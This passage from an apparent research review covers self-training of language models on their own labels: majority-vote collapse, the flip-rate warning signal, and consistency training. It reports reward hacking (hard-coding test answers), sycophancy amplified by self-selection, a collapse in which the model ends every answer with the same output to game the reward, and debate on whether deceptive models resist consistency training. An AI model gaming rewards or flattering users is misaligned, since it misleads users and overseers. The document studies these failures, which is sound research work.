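Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the late stage of the decline. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses the same majority reward with 32 answers per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems that were in none of them.

The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever set it trained on. On two of the sets, this peak matched the best result from training with true labels. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with true labels eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The self-assigned reward and the model's KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same time as the fall. A similar collapse occurred on MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems,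 after more than two passes through it.

When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If the model ends every response with "1", all 32 samples agree on every question, and every response gets the maximum reward of 1.

A model would get just as much reward if it gave each question its own answer and repeated that answer every time, which is the outcome the theorem predicts. But a model that trains on thousands of new questions has to become consistent on each of them, and one habit that works for all questions may be easier to learn than thousands of separate answers. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the majority answer to a question never changes, but in a collapse it changes on nearly every question.

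Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid or delay this:

- **Stopping early.** They held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with true labels, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this worked well, but it needs some ground truth.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted once on every problem, and these votes stayed in place for the whole run. Training was much more stable and the results were about as good. With fixed labels, answering "1" to everything earns nothing on most problems, so the shortcut stops paying.
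- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the model's samples agreed most. The model kept improving for three passes through this subset and did about as well as one trained with true labels on all of DAPO. Choosing the subset by true accuracy also worked, but choosing it by agreement needs no answer key.

Keeping labels fixed or selecting questions for agreement can still teach the model a wrong answer that it gives consistently. A fixed label is never corrected if it is wrong, and selecting for agreement keeps the questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

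### How right answers disappear

A model can stop giving the right answer to a single question long before the whole model collapses. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Across two benchmarks, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems before training and continued to do so. Accuracy fell on another 21.6% that they could initially solve, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

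Lin and colleagues found that, on the problems that ended badly, the right answer's share of Llama-3.2-3B's votes on MATH-500 fell from about 58% at the start of training to almost none in the final third. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win the vote, the *correct-answer extinction window*.

The earlier example shows why the window closes. With 64 samples per vote, an answer at 35% beats one at 40% in about three votes out of ten, so the label switches back and forth at first. Each win makes the next more likely, and eventually one answer takes a clear lead. If the wrong answer does so and wins every vote from then on, six full steps bring the right answer down to 0.2%. A set of 64 samples then has a 13% chance of containing the right answer. An answer that isn't sampled can't earn a reward, so even a switch to true labels would give the model little to learn from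 on that question.

Some of the decline that Lin and colleagues found is due to selection, because they chose problems that the model did badly on by the end of training. Their claim that average accuracy hides the damage is also doubtful. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, they class 53.8% of the problems as degraded and report that accuracy on these fell by an average of 63 percentage points. This alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and hardly any problems improved enough to offset it. Yet they report that overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These results can't both be true of the same model, though they may come from different points in the run.

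### The flip rate and TTRL-Guard

The switching gives a warning that needs no answer key. For each problem, Lin and colleagues compute the *flip rate*, the share of the last $W$ steps in which the majority answer changed:

$$\text{FR}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_s \ne \hat y_{s-1}\big],$$

where $\hat y_s$ is the majority answer at step $s$. If the answers over six steps are 12, 10, 12, 12, 10 and 10, three of the five transitions are changes, and the flip rate is 0.6. It tends to rise early in training, while two answers compete, and to fall when one of them wins. In the case of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped. The drop also came before the model's accuracy visibly fell.

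Lin and colleagues built a training method, TTRL-Guard, that responds to the flip rate in three ways:

1. *Smaller updates for unstable labels.* A problem counts for less while its majority answer keeps changing, and for less again if the samples also agree strongly at that moment. There is also a small reduction for problems on which one answer has dominated from the start.
2. *A small reward for strong minorities.* While the flip rate is above a threshold, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes gets a small positive reward.
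3. *Skipped updates.* If a problem's answers once competed but its samples now mostly agree, the method leaves it out of some updates at random. It skips at most a quarter of the problems at any step.

The reduction in the first part has to apply to the problem's whole contribution to the update, as it does in the method's final objective. Multiplying all of a problem's rewards by the same number would have no effect, because the usual advantage formula divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier.

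The table gives the average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. SCOPE and CoVerRL are two other methods for repairing majority-vote labels.

| Model | Before training | Plain majority vote | TTRL-Guard | Better of SCOPE and CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.5% |

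TTRL-Guard beat the plain vote on all three models, by two to five points. The share of degraded problems for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, though Lin and colleagues elsewhere give the first figure as 53.8%. The largest gain they report, from 15.6% to 24.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, is on a benchmark of only 30 problems with four answers each, so it amounts to two or three problems.

None of the three interventions identifies which competing answer is right. The small reward protects minority answers whether they are right or wrong, and the method can't distinguish problems where the model settled on the right answer after a contest from those where it settled on a wrong one. The method mainly slows the sharpening while the model has yet to settle on an answer. According to Lin and colleagues, this helps most when the model starts out right about 30–70% of the time. They add that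 the thresholds may need tuning for each dataset, which would normally require some true labels.

### Small datasets and wrong labels that helped

Some results seem to contradict this picture. He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. It collapsed on subsets of 512 problems or more but not on subsets of 32 or 128, even though its samples soon agreed almost completely on the set of 32. The result was the same across three random seeds. Training directly on a test set of 40 competition problems was also stable, and it improved accuracy on a separate set too.

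They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 labels were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy still rose on two sets of other problems. In a smaller test, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong labels made the model solve two problems it had not trained on. But the same two problems had gone from wrong to right in the experiment with 25 problems, so they may have been unusually easy to get the model to solve.

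The advantage formula explains part of this. Once all the samples for a problem agree, every advantage is zero and training on that problem no longer changes the model. With 30 or 40 problems, this happens quickly. Shafayat and colleagues saw it when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model ended up answering nearly every problem consistently, but its answers still differed from problem to problem, and its accuracy stayed high. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards consistency.

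The model also changed less when trained on small datasets. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 training problems and twice that with 512. He et al. suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others. This would explain the lack of damage, but not the improvement on problems outside the training set.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

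Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the improvement by looking at a whole batch instead of a single problem. Each problem contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's weights, and training adds these gradients into one change. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem unless many other labels are wrong in a similar way.

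How much the errors matter depends on how they add up. For $B$ vectors $v_i$ with a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

If the vectors point in unrelated directions, $\rho$ is 0 and the length of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$. If they share a direction, the length eventually grows as $B$.

Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and each moves the model one unit in the same useful direction. The 128 problems with wrong labels also each add an error of length 3. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $3\sqrt{128} = 34$, compared with 256 for the useful part. If the same 128 errors all point the same way, their sum has a length of 384, and the batch moves the model mostly in the wrong direction.

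Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before any training. The errors from wrong majorities were about as unrelated as the effects of random rewards, while the gradients from true labels clearly shared a direction. After correcting for noise, the estimated cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average true-label update was between 0.997 and 1.013. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

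They also compared random errors with consistent ones. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule, which gave the wrong reward to the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, lowered the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. These results show the same contrast in a language model as the two arithmetic files at the start of the report.

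During training, Qwen3-4B improved on problems it had never seen. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was right for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Far fewer changed from right to wrong. In this way, a model can do better than its original majority vote, which is impossible under the single-question theorem.

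True labels still worked better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Single answers gained nearly as much from self-labels (23.7 points) as from true labels (26.2 points), so most of what the self-labels added was sharpening. Wilson and colleagues don't fully explain the gap, but they found that errors from successive steps weren't quite independent and built up slightly faster than random errors would.

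They also tested labels that the original model fixed in advance, one of the measures that had kept training stable for Shafayat and colleagues. These labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but much less of the update they produced pointed in the true-label direction. Fixing the labels may therefore sacrifice some of the early gain for stability.

The training runs cover one model and 20 steps, so they explain the rise better than the fall. The same reasoning suggests how the fall might begin, because ending every response with the same answer is an error that all questions share. Once one answer starts to win votes on many unrelated questions, the errors push training in the same direction, and a larger batch no longer cancels them.

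This reasoning also helps reconcile the results of Lin and colleagues with the repairs on unseen problems. Their models returned to the same problems many times, so each problem's small effect could add up, whereas Wilson and colleagues looked at problems outside the training set. The reasoning is less useful for explaining the gain with the 32 wrongly labelled problems, because a batch of 32 is small for errors to cancel in. That gain may come from something more general, such as learning to put the final answer in the expected format. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the labels may have contributed little.

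### Signals that need no answer key

He and colleagues propose counting the training steps until reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more when trained with true labels. He and colleagues say this measure needs no ground truth, but calculating reward accuracy requires an answer key.

We can measure how quickly the training reward levels off without a labelled test set. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on eight problems with true labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its maximum reward and gained about 30 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps and gained about 11 points, apparently because it memorised the answers. Llama's outputs stayed more varied than Qwen's throughout, so variety alone does not show that training is going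 well.

| Signal | What it can warn of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples jumps towards 100% | The start of a collapse on a large dataset | Whether the agreed answers are right; small datasets can reach full agreement without a collapse |
| Unrelated questions get the same final answer | A collapse into one fixed answer | Wrong answers that differ from question to question |
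| The flip rate rises and then drops | A contested question settling on one answer | Which answer won; questions where a wrong answer led from the start |
| KL divergence from the original model jumps | A change in how the model answers questions in general | Wrong answers memorised on a small dataset, which barely move the model |
| Token entropy falls quickly | Sharpening that has gone too far | Collapsed models whose text is nearly random before a fixed answer; entropy also falls in successful training |
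| Answers become very short or repetitive | Exploitation of a confidence reward | Gradual decline under majority voting, which scores only the final answer |
| The reward levels off very early | Memorisation of the training problems | A slow rise towards wrong labels |

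## Which errors self-training strengthens and which it removes

Training on self-labels can remove one kind of error from a model while making another more common. In a simple version, a model writes several answers to a question, scores them, and trains on the one with the highest score. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) prove when choosing answers this way makes a fault more common and when it makes the fault rarer. They also trained faulty models on their own outputs, but their proposition explains only a small part of the results.

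### When picking the best answer makes errors more common

Suppose a model draws $k$ independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ has some fault. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a single random answer, and increasing $k$ never lowers that probability. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the opposite holds.

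The proof compares the highest of $k$ scores with a single score. If one answer scores $t$ or less with probability $F(t)$, all $k$ answers do so with probability $F(t)^k$, which is at most $F(t)$. So the highest score tends to be higher than a single score. The choice depends only on the scores, so a chosen answer with score $s$ still has probability $\eta(s)$ of being faulty. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore gives more weight to the fault rate at high scores.

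The table applies this to wrong answers, using invented error rates for two kinds of arithmetic question and three equally likely bands of confidence.

| Confidence | One answer ($k=1$) | Best of three ($k=3$) | Wrong, simple sums | Wrong, mixed expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Middle | 33% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 33% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| **Error rate, $k=1$** | | | **33%** | **33%** |
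| **Error rate, $k=3$** | | | **17%** | **50%** |

The model is wrong equally often on simple sums and mixed expressions, but on mixed expressions its wrong answers are the ones it is confident in. Picking the best of three answers halves the errors on simple sums and increases those on mixed expressions by half. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the overall error rate rises only from 33.3% to 33.7%.

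Africa and Mani use "iff" (if and only if) in the proposition's heading but prove only one direction. If the fault is most common at middling scores, for example, the effect depends on the exact shape of the curve.

### Seven methods and four implanted faults

Africa and Mani used fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) to give open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models. They measured how often each model showed its fault, had it label new prompts, trained it on those labels, and measured the fault again.

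Five of the seven methods produce text for the model to imitate:

- *Self-confidence* draws three replies and keeps the one with the highest mean log-probability.
- *Diverse decoding* writes three replies using different sampling procedures, and a small separate model picks one.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps a reply only if it means the same as one written with step-by-step reasoning or in a structured format.
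- *Self-refinement* has the model revise its own draft and trains on the revision.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its reply from 0 to 5, then trains on the reply with the score attached.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the prompt containing the cue as it would to the one without it. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the first prompt to match those on the second.

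The table shows the share of runs across all seven methods in which each fault became less common. The last column gives the average change in percentage points for the five text methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | What the model does | Runs in which it fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 72% of 160 | −1.8 |
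| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is marked, for example by hard-coding the answers to the tests | 63% of 175 | −9.1 |
| Spurious correlation | Relies on an incidental clue, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance" | 50% of 173 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 25% of 174 | +4.2 |

The shares reflect only the direction of each change, and many of the changes were small. Emergent misalignment fell most often, but the text methods reduced it by less than two points on average. Many of the runs start from the same faulty model, so they aren't independent, and the very small p-values that Africa and Mani report overstate the certainty.

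BCT and ACT had much larger effects, lowering reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 points and raising sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points. But the resulting models scored only 26% and 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% for the text methods. Part of the fall in reward hacking may have occurred because the models had become too weak to exploit a marking scheme. The size of the MMLU loss is uncertain because the paper's averages by method and by model don't agree.

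### How agreeing with a user becomes a correct label

The sycophancy experiment shows how a wrong answer can become a training target. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 20 greatest common divisor problems, which involve finding the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. In the confirmation examples, a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, doing so 78% of the time on average before any self-training.

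Suppose a user writes that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and asks whether that's right. The correct answer is 6. The model writes three replies. Two briefly confirm the 8, with mean log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3. The third works through the problem and gets 6, with a mean log-probability of −0.5. Selecting by self-confidence keeps the reply that scored −0.2, and the model trains on it as if it were correct. Drawing more replies would not help if confirmations usually score highest, as wrong answers do for the mixed expressions in the first table.

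Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is a coherent habit, whereas reward hacking is brittle. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the attempts to exploit a task varied widely. They also found that labels from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

This evidence is only indirect, because it compares two models instead of testing how stable one model's behaviour is, and it covers only two of the four faults. Researchers would need to measure stability before training, predict which faults will grow, and check the prediction afterwards.

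### Training on outputs that nobody selected

Africa and Mani ran a simpler procedure to separate the effect of selection from the effect of training on self-written text. The model wrote one reply to each prompt at temperature zero and was then trained on these replies, with no scoring, filtering or revision. They did this with four models and five random seeds, giving 20 runs per fault.

Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Much of the improvement with the text methods therefore doesn't require picking the better outputs. Africa and Mani attribute this improvement to a shift in the kind of text the model trains on, but say a full causal explanation is still missing.

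Tests with different numbers of candidates fit this. On reward hacking in one 8-billion-parameter model, two of three methods worked best with a single candidate, and the third did nearly as well with one as with four, its best setting.

The results for sycophancy were different. It fell by 0.7 points on average with unselected outputs, but rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and refinement contribute to the rise. They got a similar result when a separate reward model picked the replies. Sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points.

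The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the fall in the other faults. Even with unselected outputs, sycophancy fell in only 30% of runs, close to the 24% for self-refinement. In comparisons on the same models and seeds, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than unselected outputs did. Temperature may also explain some of the difference, because the unselected replies were generated at temperature zero, while self-confidence used samples at 0.7. Africa and Mani take self-refinement as evidence against this explanation because its drafts are generated at temperature zero, but its revisions are sampled at 0.6.

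### How much the proposition explains

The proposition is mathematically valid, but it covers little of what the seven methods do. In the main experiments, only self-confidence and diverse decoding choose the highest-scoring of several replies, and the proof requires those replies to be independent draws from the same distribution, which diverse decoding's are not. The proposition also describes only the faults in the labels, not those in the model trained on them.

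Africa and Mani tested the proposition by sorting outputs into tenths by score and measuring how often the outputs in each tenth were faulty. For both reward hacking and sycophancy, the rate usually varied by less than ten percentage points across the tenths. If it rose steadily by ten points from the lowest-scored outputs to the highest, picking the highest-scored of three outputs would raise the fault rate in the labels by only 2.5 points. That could account for part of the 4.2-point rise in sycophancy with self-confidence. If the rate instead fell by ten points, the same selection would lower the fault rate by 2.5 points, which is far too little to explain the 27.7-point fall in reward hacking with diverse decoding.

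These curves combine many prompts, while the proposition applies to each prompt separately. Averaging the two kinds of question in the first table gives error rates of 35%, 30% and 35% for low, middle and high confidence. That curve is almost flat, yet selection greatly reduces errors on one kind of question and greatly increases them on the other. A flat curve is therefore evidence that selection has little effect on average, but selection may still strengthen some kinds of error and reduce others.

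### How far the results apply to other models

Africa and Mani implanted all the faults by fine-tuning, using only about 20 examples for sycophancy. Faults that arise during ordinary training may be more or less stable than these. Only the divisor task directly involves a model accepting a wrong answer, so the results for the other faults are at best an analogy for mathematical or factual errors.

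The rise in sycophancy also depends on a model's earlier training. The text methods raised it by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions. Most chatbots have had such training, but the larger figure is the relevant one for developers who apply these methods to a base model before that training.

Model size may also matter. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and did not fall in any of the ten runs, the reverse of the result for smaller models. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit tasks more coherently. Each of these two models had only one random seed, so the reversal could depend on how the fault happened to develop with that seed.

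Self-training can also change behaviour that the original fault test doesn't cover. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after self-training. The score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

### The case for training models to be consistent

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency. Standard training judges each answer separately, but some failures show up only when answers to related prompts are compared. The paper treats sycophancy as one such failure, because the answer changes with the user's opinion when it should stay the same.

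They define a function $\phi$ that is 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. One version of their proposal is to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is a standard training objective for a model with weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. In the divisor example, one user might claim that the answer is 8 and another that it is 6. The table shows four ways a model could respond.

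| Reply to the user who says 8 | Reply to the user who says 6 | $\phi$ | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's 8" | "Yes, it's 6" | −1 | 1 of 2 |
| "No, it's 6" | "Yes, it's 6" | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| "Yes, it's 8" | "No, it's 8" | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| "I can't say" | "I can't say" | 0 | 0 of 2 |

Consistency rules out agreeing with both users, but it can't distinguish the correct pair of replies from the other two consistent pairs. Pres and colleagues recognise this and recommend training on ground truth as well as consistency to prevent trivial solutions. They also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious. They don't argue for perfect consistency, and they cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy.

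The two papers also often mean different things by consistency. A model that agrees with every user can give the same reply each time it sees the same prompt, but it is inconsistent in Pres and colleagues' sense because its answer changes from one user to the next. Methods such as self-confidence, which compare replies to a single prompt, therefore don't test their proposal for sycophancy.

BCT and ACT come closer, since both train a model to ignore a cue such as the user's opinion. Here the evidence does seem to conflict. Africa and Mani found that both methods raised sycophancy on average, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that both reduced it in Google's Gemma and Gemini models.

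Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option. With bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), they trained models to respond to the version with that sentence as they would to the plain version. This reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on MMLU. In a separate test without training, they copied the activations from the plain prompt into a 2-billion-parameter model while it processed the prompt with the user's opinion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

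Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. An ordinary model usually answers the plain prompt well, so copying that answer removes the user's influence. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers they copied were often sycophantic too.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In their published example, the plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no user's answer to agree with. Other differences may also matter. Africa and Mani trained for three passes through the data instead of one, and their BCT and ACT models scored close to chance on MMLU, unlike Irpan and colleagues' models.

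At best, BCT makes a model as accurate on biased prompts as it already is on plain ones. If a model answers 90% of plain questions correctly but only 50% when a user suggests a wrong answer, perfect consistency would raise the second figure to 90% but would not correct the remaining 10%. A model that gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 when the user suggests no answer would learn to give 20 whatever the user suggests.

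Two papers disagree about how consistency training affects models that deliberately hide their aims, and neither tests its prediction. Pres and colleagues accept that a consistent model could still be unsafe, but expect deception to become harder to sustain if a model's actions must match its explanations across many situations. Africa and Mani expect deception to be a coherent fault, the kind they think consistency training strengthens.

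## Adding information the model does not have

If a model answers 20 to 2 + 3 × 4 however the question is phrased, consistency alone cannot teach it that the answer is 14. The right answer has to come from elsewhere, such as a program, another model or a person. Some remedies for wrong self-labels bring in such outside information and can reduce systematic error. Others use the model's own answers more carefully, which mainly reduces sampling error and slows the drift towards a wrong majority answer.

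### Using the model's own answers more carefully

Rewording a question is an easy way to get a different set of answers from the same model. In one version of *Co-rewarding*, a model answers each question several times in its original wording and several times in a new wording with the same meaning. The majority answer to each wording then becomes the label for the other.

Suppose the reworded version of 2 + 3 × 4 asks for the total cost of one £2 item and three £4 items. A model that works from left to right on the bare expression may still get the reworded question right. Say it draws eight samples for each wording, answering 20 six times and 14 twice on the original, and 14 seven times and 20 once on the reworded question. The swap changes the original's label from 20 to 14, so training rewards the two right samples. But it also changes the reworded question's label from 14 to 20, so training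 there rewards the one wrong sample and none of the seven right ones.

Rewording a question also helps only with errors that depend on the wording. A model that has wrongly learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal will probably give that answer however the question is phrased.

Another version of *Co-rewarding* takes its labels from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights lag behind those of the model being trained. A new tendency in the trained model therefore has to last for a while before it affects the labels. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH problems.

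| Benchmark | Plain majority vote | Swapped labels | Delayed teacher | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| MATH-500 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| AMC | 49.1% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

Both versions beat the plain vote on three benchmarks but not on AIME 2024, the hardest, though the differences there are less than half a problem out of 30. On GSM8K they also beat training on true labels. Self-labels cannot be more accurate than true labels, so part of the gain must come from something else, perhaps steadier training.

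Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, replace the single winning answer with a soft vote. Every distinct answer serves as a label, and the more samples gave an answer, the more weight it has. Suppose eight samples split four, three and one. Under a plain vote, the advantage formula gives each of the four winners +1 and each of the others −1. If each answer's weight equals its share of the samples, the leading answer gets +0.16, the runner-up −0.06 and the lone answer −0.46. The runner-up, which may be right, loses very little ground. (Yu and colleagues use a bell-shaped curve to set the weights, so their exact numbers would differ.)

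RESTRAIN has two further rules that apply when agreement is low. If the largest group of matching answers is below a minimum size, the method treats every answer as wrong and makes them all less likely. It also gives less weight to questions on which the original model's samples disagreed. Although the paper's abstract mentions penalising overconfident answers, a wrong answer shared by 95% of the samples avoids the penalty, and its question gets one of the larger weights.

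RESTRAIN still produces large gains. After training with it on about 14,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for a plain vote and 51.4% for true labels. RESTRAIN came this close to true labels largely because of one science benchmark, where it scored 80.9% and true labels scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, compared with 40.0% for the plain vote and 49.0% for true labels. Yu and colleagues also report a relative gain of 140.7% with a different model, whose score on AIME 2025 rose from 2.7% to 6.5%.

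A soft vote, like the small reward for minority answers in TTRL-Guard, preserves correct answers that the model sometimes gives but cannot add ones it never gives.

### Checking each answer by running code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a computer program to the vote. Its method, T3RL, works as follows:

1. The model draws 64 answers to a question, as in TTRL.
2. For each one, a verifier (a language model) reads the question and the solution and writes a short program to compute the answer.
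3. A code interpreter runs the program. The sample passes if the program's result matches its final answer.
4. Each sample that passes counts as $\omega$ votes, and every other sample counts as one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the label.

If $n_a$ samples gave answer $a$ and $k_a$ of them passed, the answer gets $n_a + (\omega - 1)k_a$ votes. The best weight in the experiments was $\omega = 5$.

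Suppose five of eight samples give 20 as the value of 2 + 3 × 4 and three give 14. A program that evaluates the expression returns 14, because programming languages follow the usual order of operations. The checks can still go wrong, and in this example one program prints the 20 from the solution it was meant to check and another crashes.

| | 20 | 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 3 |
| Samples that pass | 1 | 2 |
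| Votes in a plain count | 5 | 3 |
| Votes with $\omega = 5$ | 9 | 11 |

The right answer now wins by 11 votes to 9. With this split and this weight, the answer 14 wins whenever it has at least one more passing sample than the answer 20.

A much larger weight would in effect discard every sample the verifier rejects, which worked less well because the verifier makes many mistakes. The verifier in the main experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model, was right about 73% of the time, and fewer than 40% of the answers it passed were correct. A pass can still be useful evidence on hard problems, where an unchecked answer is even less likely to be right.

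On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 15.8% accuracy with a plain vote and 20.8% with T3RL. When the verifier judged solutions without running code, accuracy was 18.3%, so the code accounted for about half of the gain. When the model acted as its own verifier, accuracy was 16.7%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, self-verification did almost as well as a separate verifier (39.8% and 40.0%, up from 36.4%).

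The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 by difficulty.

| Level | Plain vote | T3RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 69.7% | 72.0% | 2.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |

The paper emphasises that the relative gain grows with difficulty, from 0.2% to 4.3%, but the gain in percentage points levels off from level 3 onwards. Checks add little when a model hardly ever finds the right answer. The weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B gained only 0.6 points on AIME 2024, from 3.5% to 4.1%.

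Running a program can catch a slip in arithmetic, but it can't show whether the program solves the right problem. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount and the question asks for its original price, which is £100. A model that misreads the question may take 20% off £80 and answer £64. If the verifier misreads it in the same way, it writes a program that multiplies 80 by 0.8. The interpreter correctly returns 64, and the wrong answer passes with five votes.

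T3RL instructs the verifier to work from the question and not to assume that the solution is right. This discourages copying, but the verifier can still misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the solution, which is most likely when a model verifies its own answers. Very small verifiers cannot follow the instruction. One with half a billion parameters often wrote programs that only printed the solution's answer. With this verifier, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 14.3%, below the plain vote's 15.7%.

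T3RL does much better when a question is easy to translate into code. In one test, the model attempted puzzles about two characters, each either a knight who always tells the truth or a knave who always lies. The verifier turned the characters' statements into logical constraints, which Z3, a constraint solver, then checked. Plain majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but T3RL raised it to 78.5%.

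### Asking a second model

Tan and colleagues designed their *cross-model probe* for errors that a model repeats in every sample. One probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The answer then goes through a second model, and another probe reads that model's activations. If the two probes give error scores $s_M$ and $s_V$, the final score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

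Tan and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on a validation set, although a fixed value of 0.5 also worked well. That value weights the two probes equally, so a wrong answer with an error score of 0.2 from the first probe and 0.8 from the second gets a combined error score of 0.5.

For self-consistent errors, the second model raised the average AUROC across four models and two question sets from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same kind of question. When the probes were trained on the other question set, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

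The choice of second model matters. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on trivia questions.

| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.951 |

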